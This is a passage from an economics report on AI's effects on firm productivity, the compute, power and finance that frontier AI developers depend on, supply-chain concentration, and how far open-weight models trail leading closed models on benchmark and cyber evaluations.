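McElheran and colleagues argue that most of the loss in these factories was real disruption rather than investment missing from the accounts. Plants that adopted more AI held more half-finished goods, which usually means one stage of production is waiting for another. They also bought more industrial robots and cut their workforces in the short term. Their profits fell too, but that would also happen at a firm investing successfully in a new process, because it would book much of the spending as a cost.

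Plants at least 25 years old had the largest losses. The instrumental-variable estimate is that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use lowered their productivity by 68%. Many of them had also dropped management routines that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with ordinary workers and making sure everyone knew the production targets. These routines gave managers information that only production-line workers had.

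McElheran and colleagues calculate that the lost routines alone would cut productivity by about 32%, and conclude that they explain roughly half of the 68% loss. This overstates the routines' share because the losses multiply. A plant that loses 32% of its productivity keeps 68%. For the total loss to reach 68%, other causes must remove more than half of what is left. On a logarithmic scale, which treats the two steps equally, the routines explain about a third of the loss.

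Like the dams that kept flour mills on water power, old plants' routines were valuable under the old way of working and less so under the new one. Young plants had little to give up. Consistent with this, older firms lost more, and the estimates imply that very young firms gained from the start. Firms that aimed to grow by entering new markets also had smaller losses.

Some of the benefit may have gone to other plants in the same company. Plants that didn't use AI themselves had about 40% higher labour productivity if they belonged to a firm that used it elsewhere. This estimate also relies on an instrumental variable and is surprisingly large. But if it is even partly right, a company's head office could see an overall gain from AI even when the manager of the plant using it saw a loss.

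These results are hard to fit with the earlier finding on American management. Bloom and colleagues found that firms got more from computers if they promoted their best people and removed poor performers. In McElheran and colleagues' data, plants with such policies used less AI, while plants that closely monitored production used more. The first study measures returns and the second measures use, and a policy that discourages adoption could still raise the return once a plant adopts. The studies also cover different technologies, and the strongest results for computers came from industries such as retail and wholesale. Still, a manager can't safely assume that what worked with computers will work with AI.

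### Which factories recovered

A J-curve involves a recovery after the initial fall, and firms that used AI in 2017 and were still operating in 2021 grew faster than others over those four years. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with 0.8% employment growth over the period, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%. Among younger plants, it was also associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity.

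Counting only surviving firms could make this recovery look better than it was. Suppose ten firms with 100 workers each adopt AI, two close, and the other eight grow by 10%. Total employment across the ten firms falls from 1,000 to 880. Judging whether AI was a good investment on average would also require knowing whether it made firms more likely to close.

McElheran and colleagues didn't know the year in which each firm adopted AI, so they couldn't say when the average firm broke even. Their firms had used AI for at most about five years when the losses appeared, if the assumption about 2012 is right, and the faster growth came over the next four. This whole period is much shorter than the generation it took to electrify factories. But four years of faster growth may not have made up all of a firm's earlier loss, and the faster growth may not continue.

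Other studies also disagree about the early losses. McElheran and colleagues mention research that infers AI use from job advertisements and finds mixed effects among large listed companies. Such companies may in fact have found adoption easier, because they have more data and can spread the cost over more plants. Results from 2021 may also not apply to a manufacturer deciding whether to adopt a language model in 2026, because a chatbot can help one employee at a time, while a new inspection system may interrupt a whole production line.

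### Why faster coding may not mean more releases

Trials of generative AI tools consistently find productivity gains, but as Soto and colleagues point out, they usually measure one task, such as how fast a programmer writes code. If other steps in the process don't speed up, a 10% improvement in that task raises the firm's productivity by less than 10%. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, says that people who rely on a model for tasks beyond its abilities may produce work that is no better or even worse.

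Suppose a software release takes 100 hours of work: 40 for coding and 60 for deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing. If AI makes coding four times as fast, coding takes 10 hours and the release takes 70, so the team can make about 43% more releases in the same time. If AI made coding instantaneous, the release would still take 60 hours, and the team could make only about 67% more.

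In this example, the other work is a bottleneck, so each further improvement in coding is worth less than the last until that work also gets faster. Hiring reviewers or automating tests would raise the return to the coding tool, which makes them complements to the tool.

Even if a company speeds up every stage of production, its customers may have no more time to try new apps. Extra releases would then mostly compete with each other, though some could still be useful, such as those that fix security faults.

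### Trials that gave businesses AI or showed them how to use it

Random assignment avoids the problem that better firms may be more likely to choose AI. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis and colleagues randomly gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on their phones, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and gave the others a standard business guide. After about five months, the AI had made no difference on average to revenue and profits. Owners who had been doing well gained roughly 15 to 20%, depending on the analysis, while those who had been doing badly lost roughly 8 to 10%.

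One explanation is that advice is more useful to owners who can tell which of it to follow, which would make business judgement a complement to the AI. But the researchers randomly assigned only the AI, so judgement may not explain the difference. Successful owners may also have had more cash to act on the advice, or customers who could afford to buy more. Newer models may also give weak businesses better advice than GPT-4 did, so the trial is stronger evidence that the same tool can help one firm and hurt another than it is of which firms would gain today.

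*Mapping AI into Production* (2026), by Kim, Kim and Koning, describes a trial with 515 start-ups. The researchers showed a randomly chosen group examples of how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. These start-ups found 44% more uses for AI and earned about 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest. Since any start-up could use AI tools, the difference came from knowing where to use them.

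This is the most direct evidence so far that a complement to AI can be worth a lot and cost little. The size of the effect is less certain, because a handful of very successful start-ups can account for much of a group's revenue. Start-ups also have few old routines, so the managers of a 30-year-old factory might learn just as much from the same examples but be able to change far less.

A full test of complementarity would compare separate groups of businesses given AI, help in reorganising, both or neither. The Kenyan trial varied only the AI and the start-up trial varied only the help, so neither fully tests for it. Help in reorganising might have raised the start-ups' revenue even without AI, so some of the gain may have been unrelated to the technology. A trial with all four groups would be hard to run now because researchers can't easily stop businesses from using AI.

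Trials also tend to be short. A five-month trial of electric motors in 1900 would mostly have recorded the cost of installing them. A trial of AI could likewise miss gains that take years to appear, as well as losses, such as junior staff never learning the work because AI does it for them.

### The dispute over national productivity

Economists disagree most about whether AI has already raised productivity across the whole economy. The economist Alex Imas at first thought that the gains found in company studies had not reached the national statistics. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to American data, Imas revised this view in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* and reported the first signs of those gains in the statistics.

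A few months later, Carollo and colleagues came to a different conclusion. They think the effect has been small so far and that the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI had spread, though they expect large and lasting effects eventually. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, describes a similar disagreement about the future. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu found it hard to foresee very large gains from the tasks AI models were meant to do, while Erik Brynjolfsson expects the technology to create the potential for massive gains.

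Adoption figures give a rough idea of how large the effect could be so far. If the 13% of American workers who use AI daily became 10% more productive, and no one else gained anything, output per worker would rise by 1.3%. Spread over three years, that is about 0.4 percentage points a year, more than half of the recent pickup that Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan report. So light use across the economy doesn't rule out a noticeable effect. But the 10% is a guess, and the timing favours Carollo and colleagues, because few people used AI daily when the pickup began in 2023.

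If AI had caused the pickup in productivity growth, the pickup should have been strongest in the industries that can use AI most. Soto and colleagues compared sectors with high exposure to AI, such as information, finance and professional services, with sectors such as construction and transport. Productivity grew faster in the exposed sectors, but it had also done so before the pickup. They found no clear change in the pattern and read this as a sign that the gains on individual tasks are not adding up to faster productivity growth.

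Comparisons between industries can also mislead, because successful industries may adopt AI sooner. *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, compares AI use by each industry in each state in 2025 and 2026 with economic performance from 2016 to 2024. Even a strong link would be weak evidence that AI raised performance, since most of the growth came before the AI use that the paper measures. The link could equally mean that growing industries had more money to spend on AI.

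The factory results make a flat national figure harder to interpret, because losses at firms that are still reorganising can offset gains at others. Separating the two requires data that track the same firms over several years, including those that close, and record when each firm started using AI and how much the firm changed. The Census surveys of manufacturers come closest, but McElheran and colleagues' performance data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

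## Spending and supply data: what frontier developers need

Developers of frontier AI buy or rent most of what they need, so company accounts, chip sales and satellite images of building sites show fairly well who has what. These sources can't show whether those resources led to a better model, because a company that doubles its spending on chips may be training a stronger model, serving twice as many customers, or just paying higher prices.

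### Chips and training compute

Analysts often measure computing power, or compute, in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that could do the same amount of calculation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference:

| Developer | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
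|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's total had grown about 17-fold in two years. In 2025, roughly half of it went to research and training and half to serving customers. The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

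World supply is growing more slowly than that. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* added that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power. Growth in computing power therefore understates the growth in the work the chips can do for customers.

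Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, was growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing three- to fourfold. The comparison is rough, and such a gap can't widen for long before higher prices or usage limits close it. Prices had already started to rise by May, when renting a chip for an hour cost about 30% more than at the start of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

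A single developer can still expand faster than the industry by renting chips that others were using, since an owner can reassign chips by signing a contract. The five developers in the table probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay its rival SpaceXAI up to $15 billion a year for all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of another.

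### Data centres and the capital to build them

A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2's computing equipment could draw 946 megawatts.

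The record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In Epoch AI's list, sites belonging to Microsoft and Meta and one that Amazon built for Anthropic have each held it. The record is a poor guide to a developer's total resources, since SpaceXAI probably had the least compute of the five developers at the end of 2025.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined plans for the whole year at between $720 billion and $740 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a total of up to $828 billion for five technology giants. Not all of this is for AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for about $51 billion of the $79 billion Amazon spent in the quarter,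 and that $51 billion includes spending on ordinary cloud services.

Data centre capacity takes time to deliver, even to companies that can pay for it. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply. Companies therefore book capacity far ahead. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed that sum to data centres, leases and energy, with Alphabet alone accounting for over a third. A rival with just as much cash may find that the next few years' capacity is already taken.

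The economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with it. Most of the money is spent on imports, so the countries that make the equipment receive much of the income from the build-out.

### Electricity

Electricity is a small part of what a data centre costs. Even if the entire $0.9 billion annual operating budget went to electricity, doubling its price would add $0.9 billion a year, or about 2% of the construction cost. A one-gigawatt site running all year would use about 0.2% of American electricity.

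Grid connections are the scarce resource. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the wait to connect a typical new power plant in the United States is now about five years, up from under two in 2008. New transmission lines can take four to eight years. Developers can save time by paying for sites that are already connected. Anthropic, for example, is getting 1.43 gigawatts from five sites, so it doesn't have to wait for one company to prepare them all.

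Two developers can't both use the full capacity of the same power connection. A developer that loses a site to a rival may have to wait years for another, so a powered site is harder to replace than a rented chip.

### Researchers and data

For the leading developers, finding people who already know how to build a frontier model is harder than paying them. By May 2026, Anthropic had about $14 million of revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, more than any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000. At Anthropic's rate, revenue of $30 billion corresponds to only about 2,100 people. Pay is therefore unlikely to stop these companies from hiring.

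Meta tried to buy this experience quickly by offering top researchers very large pay packages. In May 2026, Epoch AI still described Meta as spending heavily to catch up. A company can therefore hire a team well before it has a leading model. A researcher works for one developer at a time, but when they move, the new employer gains their knowledge and the old one usually keeps much of it, because their former colleagues know it too.

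Data differ from the other inputs because any number of developers can train on the same web page at once. Records of how customers use a model are an exception, because the model's provider can keep them private. It is hard to tell from spending figures what these records are worth. For example, Epoch AI's breakdown of costs at three AI companies has categories for compute and staff but none for data.

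### Revenue and outside finance

In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was then less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for this infrastructure, much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged.

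About $34.5 billion of the debt is for chips. Investors lend to a company that exists only for this deal. It buys systems built around Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip designer Broadcom covers most of the possible loss on $30 billion of the debt. Investors charge 5.75% on the largest part that Broadcom protects and 8.5% on the part it doesn't. (The unprotected lenders are also last in line for repayment, so Broadcom's promise explains only some of the difference.)

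Broadcom takes this risk because it profits when more of these systems are sold. Google gives similar support to the data centres, although its AI lab, DeepMind, competes with Anthropic. This support lets a developer with a short financial record borrow partly on its suppliers' reputation.

Finance became available faster than chips or grid connections, and Anthropic's rivals can get it too. Broadcom and two of the investors describe the chip deal as the first of many that would together supply more than 20 gigawatts to Anthropic, OpenAI and others through 2028. Chinese developers have much less revenue to borrow against. The six leading ones earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

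### Where supply is concentrated

Akimitsu compares the layers of the AI supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares, so that a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of many tiny suppliers scores close to zero. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. These are Akimitsu's figures as of July 2026:

| Layer | Index |
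|---|---|
| Use of frontier models, by provider | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 |
| Frontier models, by developer's country | 5,539 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 |
| Gallium production, by country | 9,804 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | about 10,000 |

Some steps of chipmaking are extremely concentrated, while the cloud market is only moderately so. But the cloud index is based on revenue from all kinds of computing, and ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than it suggests. Five cloud firms owned about 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

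The index for models is probably also too low. It is based on data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. In July, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of OpenRouter's activity, but Carollo and colleagues cite a poll in which fewer than 6% of consumers who use AI used open models. An index based on revenue could be much higher, because two companies with 35% of the market each would alone bring it to 2,450.

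The index by country is 5,539. Two countries with equal shares would score 5,000, so this figure reflects a field in which the United States and China released most of the models. It is based on only 23 models released by July. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 frontier models and American organisations released 68, which gives an index of about 4,000.

A supplier's monopoly doesn't necessarily help the leading developer, because its rivals depend on the same supplier. High-bandwidth memory, for example, now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components. If its price rises, everyone who buys those chips pays more. The leader benefits only if it reserved its supply earlier or can pay more than the others.

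### The loop from compute to revenue and back

Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that an advantage might build on itself, but doesn't test the идea. In this account, compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and their payments finance the next generation of infrastructure.

Even if every link works, the gap may not compound. If each unit of compute earns enough to buy another, the leader and the follower both double their compute, and the ratio between them stays the same. For that ratio to grow, the leader must earn more per unit of compute than the follower, for example because customers pay a premium for the best model.

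Spending data show little about how compute leads to better models. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, and its model ranked above OpenAI's on Artificial Analysis' index in late 2026. OpenAI's lead in compute didn't guarantee it the better model, but Anthropic had also bought much more compute by the time of that ranking.

There is better evidence that good models bring in customers. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $47 billion by May 2026, mostly during a boom in demand for coding and other long tasks. Anthropic had long been growing faster than its larger rival, OpenAI. Epoch AI calculated that after each company reached $1 billion in annualised revenue, Anthropic's grew about tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. Marketing and product design may explain part of the difference.

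Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to nearly $10 billion in the third. It has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, compared with threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI probably still spends more, since it planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter.

These two links seem to work quickly, but here they helped a follower catch up. A developer with less compute sold a product that customers wanted and used the money to narrow the gap. The same loop could extend a lead if the company with the most compute also had the most attractive model. This is only one pair of companies over a short period, so it can't show which outcome is more common.

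### What can break the loop

Serving customers uses compute, so a developer can't spend all its revenue on the next model. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that a customer who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much. Suppose a developer sells $10 billion of AI services that cost $6 billion to provide, leaving $4 billion for its next model. If a cheaper rival forces it to cut prices by 30% and its sales volume stays the same, it has only $1 billion left for that model.

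The supply of compute also limits how fast frontier developers can grow. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% after five, after which they could hardly grow faster than the industry. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, the industry's capital spending, already near $1 trillion a year, would have to more than double every year. Until supply catches up, some of the extra spending only raises prices.

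The cloud companies that own the chips are also running short of spare cash. Their capital spending has grown by about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow has grown by about 23%. Epoch AI projected that capital spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, it did so at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. All three were still profitable, because accounts spread the cost of a data centre over many years. The Decoder reports that Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon has sold bonds.

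Investors may not always agree to this. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, though slower growth in its search business was also a reason. Debt would make a downturn worse for developers. Anthropic, for example, owes its lease payments even if its customers leave. Broadcom and Google, whose guarantees made the build-out easier to finance, would then bear part of the loss.

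Chips also give a developer less of an advantage as they age. Google spreads the cost of its servers over six years in its accounts, but AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, by the fifth year of a lease, a newcomer could buy the same computing power for about a third of the original price. A developer whose compute quadruples every year has acquired three-quarters of it in the past twelve months, so its lead depends mostly on what it can buy next. For now, the rise in rental prices suggests that the shortage is keeping older chips valuable.

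### How governments change the supply

A government can stop a company from getting an input it can afford. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips. It began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply. Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that the price hardly matters to manufacturers, but they would have to stop production if they ran out.

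The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Chinese manufacturers can't easily replace them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China's Huawei in 2026, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory is set to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's total computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

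Chinese chips are also more expensive to use. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives its capital cost as $6.4 billion for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about $79,000 each, compared with about $50,000 each at the Amazon site built for Anthropic. The software for Chinese chips is also less reliable, and Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

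Export rules can matter more to China's supply of AI computing power than several years of domestic investment. The Council on Foreign Relations, which favours keeping the controls, estimates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

Until recently, Chinese developers could get around the restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, because rules about shipping chips to China did not apply to chips that never entered the country. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. For Chinese developers, the rule at least partly closes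 the quick route to more compute that Anthropic used when it rented a rival's data centre.

Moonshot, the developer of the strongest open-weight model, reportedly expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to such chips entirely. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) attributes this forecast to unnamed sources. The rule allows for licences, so Moonshot may not lose all of its access. Each new model could also be a larger improvement, so progress might not halve. But users would wait a year or more for each one, while American developers released new models in the meantime.

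## Model performance data: whether a computing lead lasts

A developer with ten times as many chips as its rival can train a much bigger model, but the rival may know how to get better performance from a small one. Separating these two advantages requires data on many models, including how much compute went into each. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) assembled such data for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

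### How much of a model's score comes from compute

Their measure of performance is MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They model each score as the result of compute, the period when the model came out, the developer, and whatever is left over:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀C + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score after a correction for guessing, and C is its training compute. The term δ depends on the release period, ν depends on the developer, and ε is specific to the model. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Odds make sense here because a model that scores 95% can't gain another ten points.

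Mertens and colleagues estimate β at 0.789, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2. This would raise a model from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%.

The equation can also express other advantages as amounts of compute. With the same compute and the same kind of developer, models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) had log-odds 0.692 higher than models from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). Getting that gain from compute alone would take about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.692/0.789)). The gain comes from progress that the whole field shared. But the estimate for the middle period was already just as high, so the 7.5-fold gain doesn't imply a steady yearly rate.

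At the frontier, compute mattered most. The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6% with roughly 5,000 times the compute. Mertens and colleagues break down the difference as follows (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding):

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
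| Progress shared by the field | +0.7 |
| Difference between the developers | +0.3 |
| Features of the particular models | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

Extra compute alone would have produced a larger improvement than the one observed. The negative entry means that GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently, relative to other OpenAI models, than Llama 2 70B did relative to other Meta models. When the calculation divides up each model's score instead of the change in score, compute explains 77% of the older model's performance and 88% of the newer one's. Mertens and colleagues summarise this as 80 to 90%.

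Across all 809 models, however, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores. Many of these models are variants of the same base model, so they share its compute and differ mainly in how they were adapted. Even among models from the same developer, those near the bottom for efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match those near the top.

The "secret sauce" in the title is the developer's own contribution, ν. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft and Nvidia about 61 times. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are roughly 9 to 13 times, but they are too imprecise to rule out no advantage at all. The study therefore provides good evidence that some companies have valuable methods of their own, but only weak evidence that this is true of the companies at the frontier. The developer's contribution also includes any help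 from "teacher models", so a company that trained on a stronger model's outputs would look efficient.

Efficiency made the most difference to small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, and shared progress and the developers' own methods contributed about equally to that drop. With smaller developers included, the compute needed fell almost 8,000-fold.

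Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay in front without superior access to compute, though a developer could have that access and still fall behind. Their data end in March 2025. They left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no figures for the compute used while answering. When these models were included, training compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor. The compute figures for the largest closed models are outside estimates, but dropping those models left the main pattern unchanged. A mathematics test gave similar results, but a regression on two tests provides little evidence about work such as writing software for a whole day.

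### How far behind the followers are

The capability lag, the time a follower takes to match a level the leader has already reached, is a more direct measure of a lead. Most estimates of it compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. Most leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies with far less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic, so the lag is a rough guide to how much advantage a computing lead gives.

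In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the average lag since January at four months, based on an index that combines many tests. Its previous estimate, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The four-month lag depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the test results to see how uncertain each model's index score was. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leader if that model scored higher than the leader in at least 5% of the samples. The lag is six months if the best estimate of the open-weight model's score has to be higher than the leader's.

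The average difference in index scores is 8 points, which also suggests a longer lag. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart, differ by about the same amount. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. At that rate, an 8-point rise takes about seven months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro shortly after its release in April. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about level with closed models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests it was about eight months behind. CAISI had fixed its set of tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made the model look bad. Its results show where the disagreement comes from:

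| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics contest (SMT 2025) | 96% | 99% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Repairs to public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | 79% |
| Translating programs into another language (PortBench, private) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

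Both models score near the top of the scale on the first two tests, which leaves little room for a gap. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging all models by one fixed set of tests for the related reason that every benchmark reflects the time when it was made. Developers can also train on public tests, or on very similar problems, which is harder to do with private tests. Epoch AI thinks this is a plausible reason why open-weight models do worse on private tests. But it doesn't explain every gap in the table, because the widest is on the hacking challenges, which are public.

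CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the same pattern in another Chinese open-weight model. GLM-5.2 scored 98% on the mathematics contest but only 42% on PortBench, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 95% and 80%. GLM-5.2's developer placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI judged its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a model six months older.

### Cyber skills and unreleased models

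Governments have measured the lag between frontier and open-weight models most carefully for hacking, because it shows defenders how long they have before anyone can download a frontier model's abilities without its safeguards. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports an earlier lag of six to ten months, for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

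GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tests of a single skill and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks, which require it to plan and carry out many steps. UK AISI regards the second figure as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. It also says the narrower gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will soon match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

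Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, trailed the best American models at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, with 41 known flaws in browser software, the best models ran code of their own choosing in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts and did better than GLM-5.2, which reached only step 11. By October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked a newer model, GLM-5.3, as the best open-weight model for hacking.

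All of these figures measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes available for testing. Leading developers don't always release their best models, for reasons of safety, cost or competition. If a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a follower matches it in August, the measured lag is four months but the true lag is seven. The four months may be what matters to customers, who couldn't buy the model before April, but a developer using the model in its own research has the lead for all seven.

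Independent estimates of the lead range from about three to ten months, depending on the tests and the period. They show that the lead has persisted since 2023, but none clearly shows it lengthening. The change in Epoch AI's estimate from three months to four is too small to establish a trend.

### How followers keep up with less compute

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If compute matters as much as Mertens and colleagues found, it is surprising that such companies are only months behind. To stay that close, followers need something that helps them more than it helps the leader. A better training method that both can use isn't enough, because a tenfold gap is still tenfold when both sides double their efficiency.

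Companies with less compute could invent better methods themselves. They have a strong reason to look for savings, and they can try risky ideas because a failed training run costs them less. But testing whether an idea works at scale takes compute, and most of the compute that AI companies pay for goes into experiments. The leaders also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI expects the leaders to invent faster, if anything.

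Copying a method takes fewer resources than inventing it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers built their own within months. DeepSeek's R1 may have needed only a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess. Much of the help followers get comes from knowing that something is possible, and researchers who change jobs bring unpublished details. But leaders can also read their followers' papers and hire their staff. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

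Distillation is the most one-sided kind of help, because only followers have a stronger model to learn from. Distillation doesn't take much data. Researchers have distilled R1 into other models with about 4 billion tokens of text, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

How much compute distillation saves depends on the test. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97%. On graduate-level science questions it scored 34%, against R1's 72%. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation can make a follower's compute go several times as far, but probably not ten times. A follower also has to do its own trial-and-error training to become good at reasoning, and the leader can restrict who uses its best models. Distillation alone cannot put a follower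 in front, because the follower needs a better model to learn from.

Costs also fall for everyone. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) estimates that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same performance by a factor of 2.8 a year. A fixed budget therefore buys about four times as much effective compute (training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) every year.

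Some rough arithmetic shows how these effects could combine. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's effective compute. If the follower's budget stays fixed, falling costs alone bring it to the leader's present level in about 20 months. If distillation and copying also make its compute four times as effective, the remaining 2.5-fold gap takes 8 months to close, or a little over 4 months if its budget also triples every year. These 8-month and 4-month results are close to the lags that Epoch AI and CAISI measured. If distillation and copying only double the effectiveness of the follower's compute, the results rise to 14 months and 8 months.

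### The dispute over distillation

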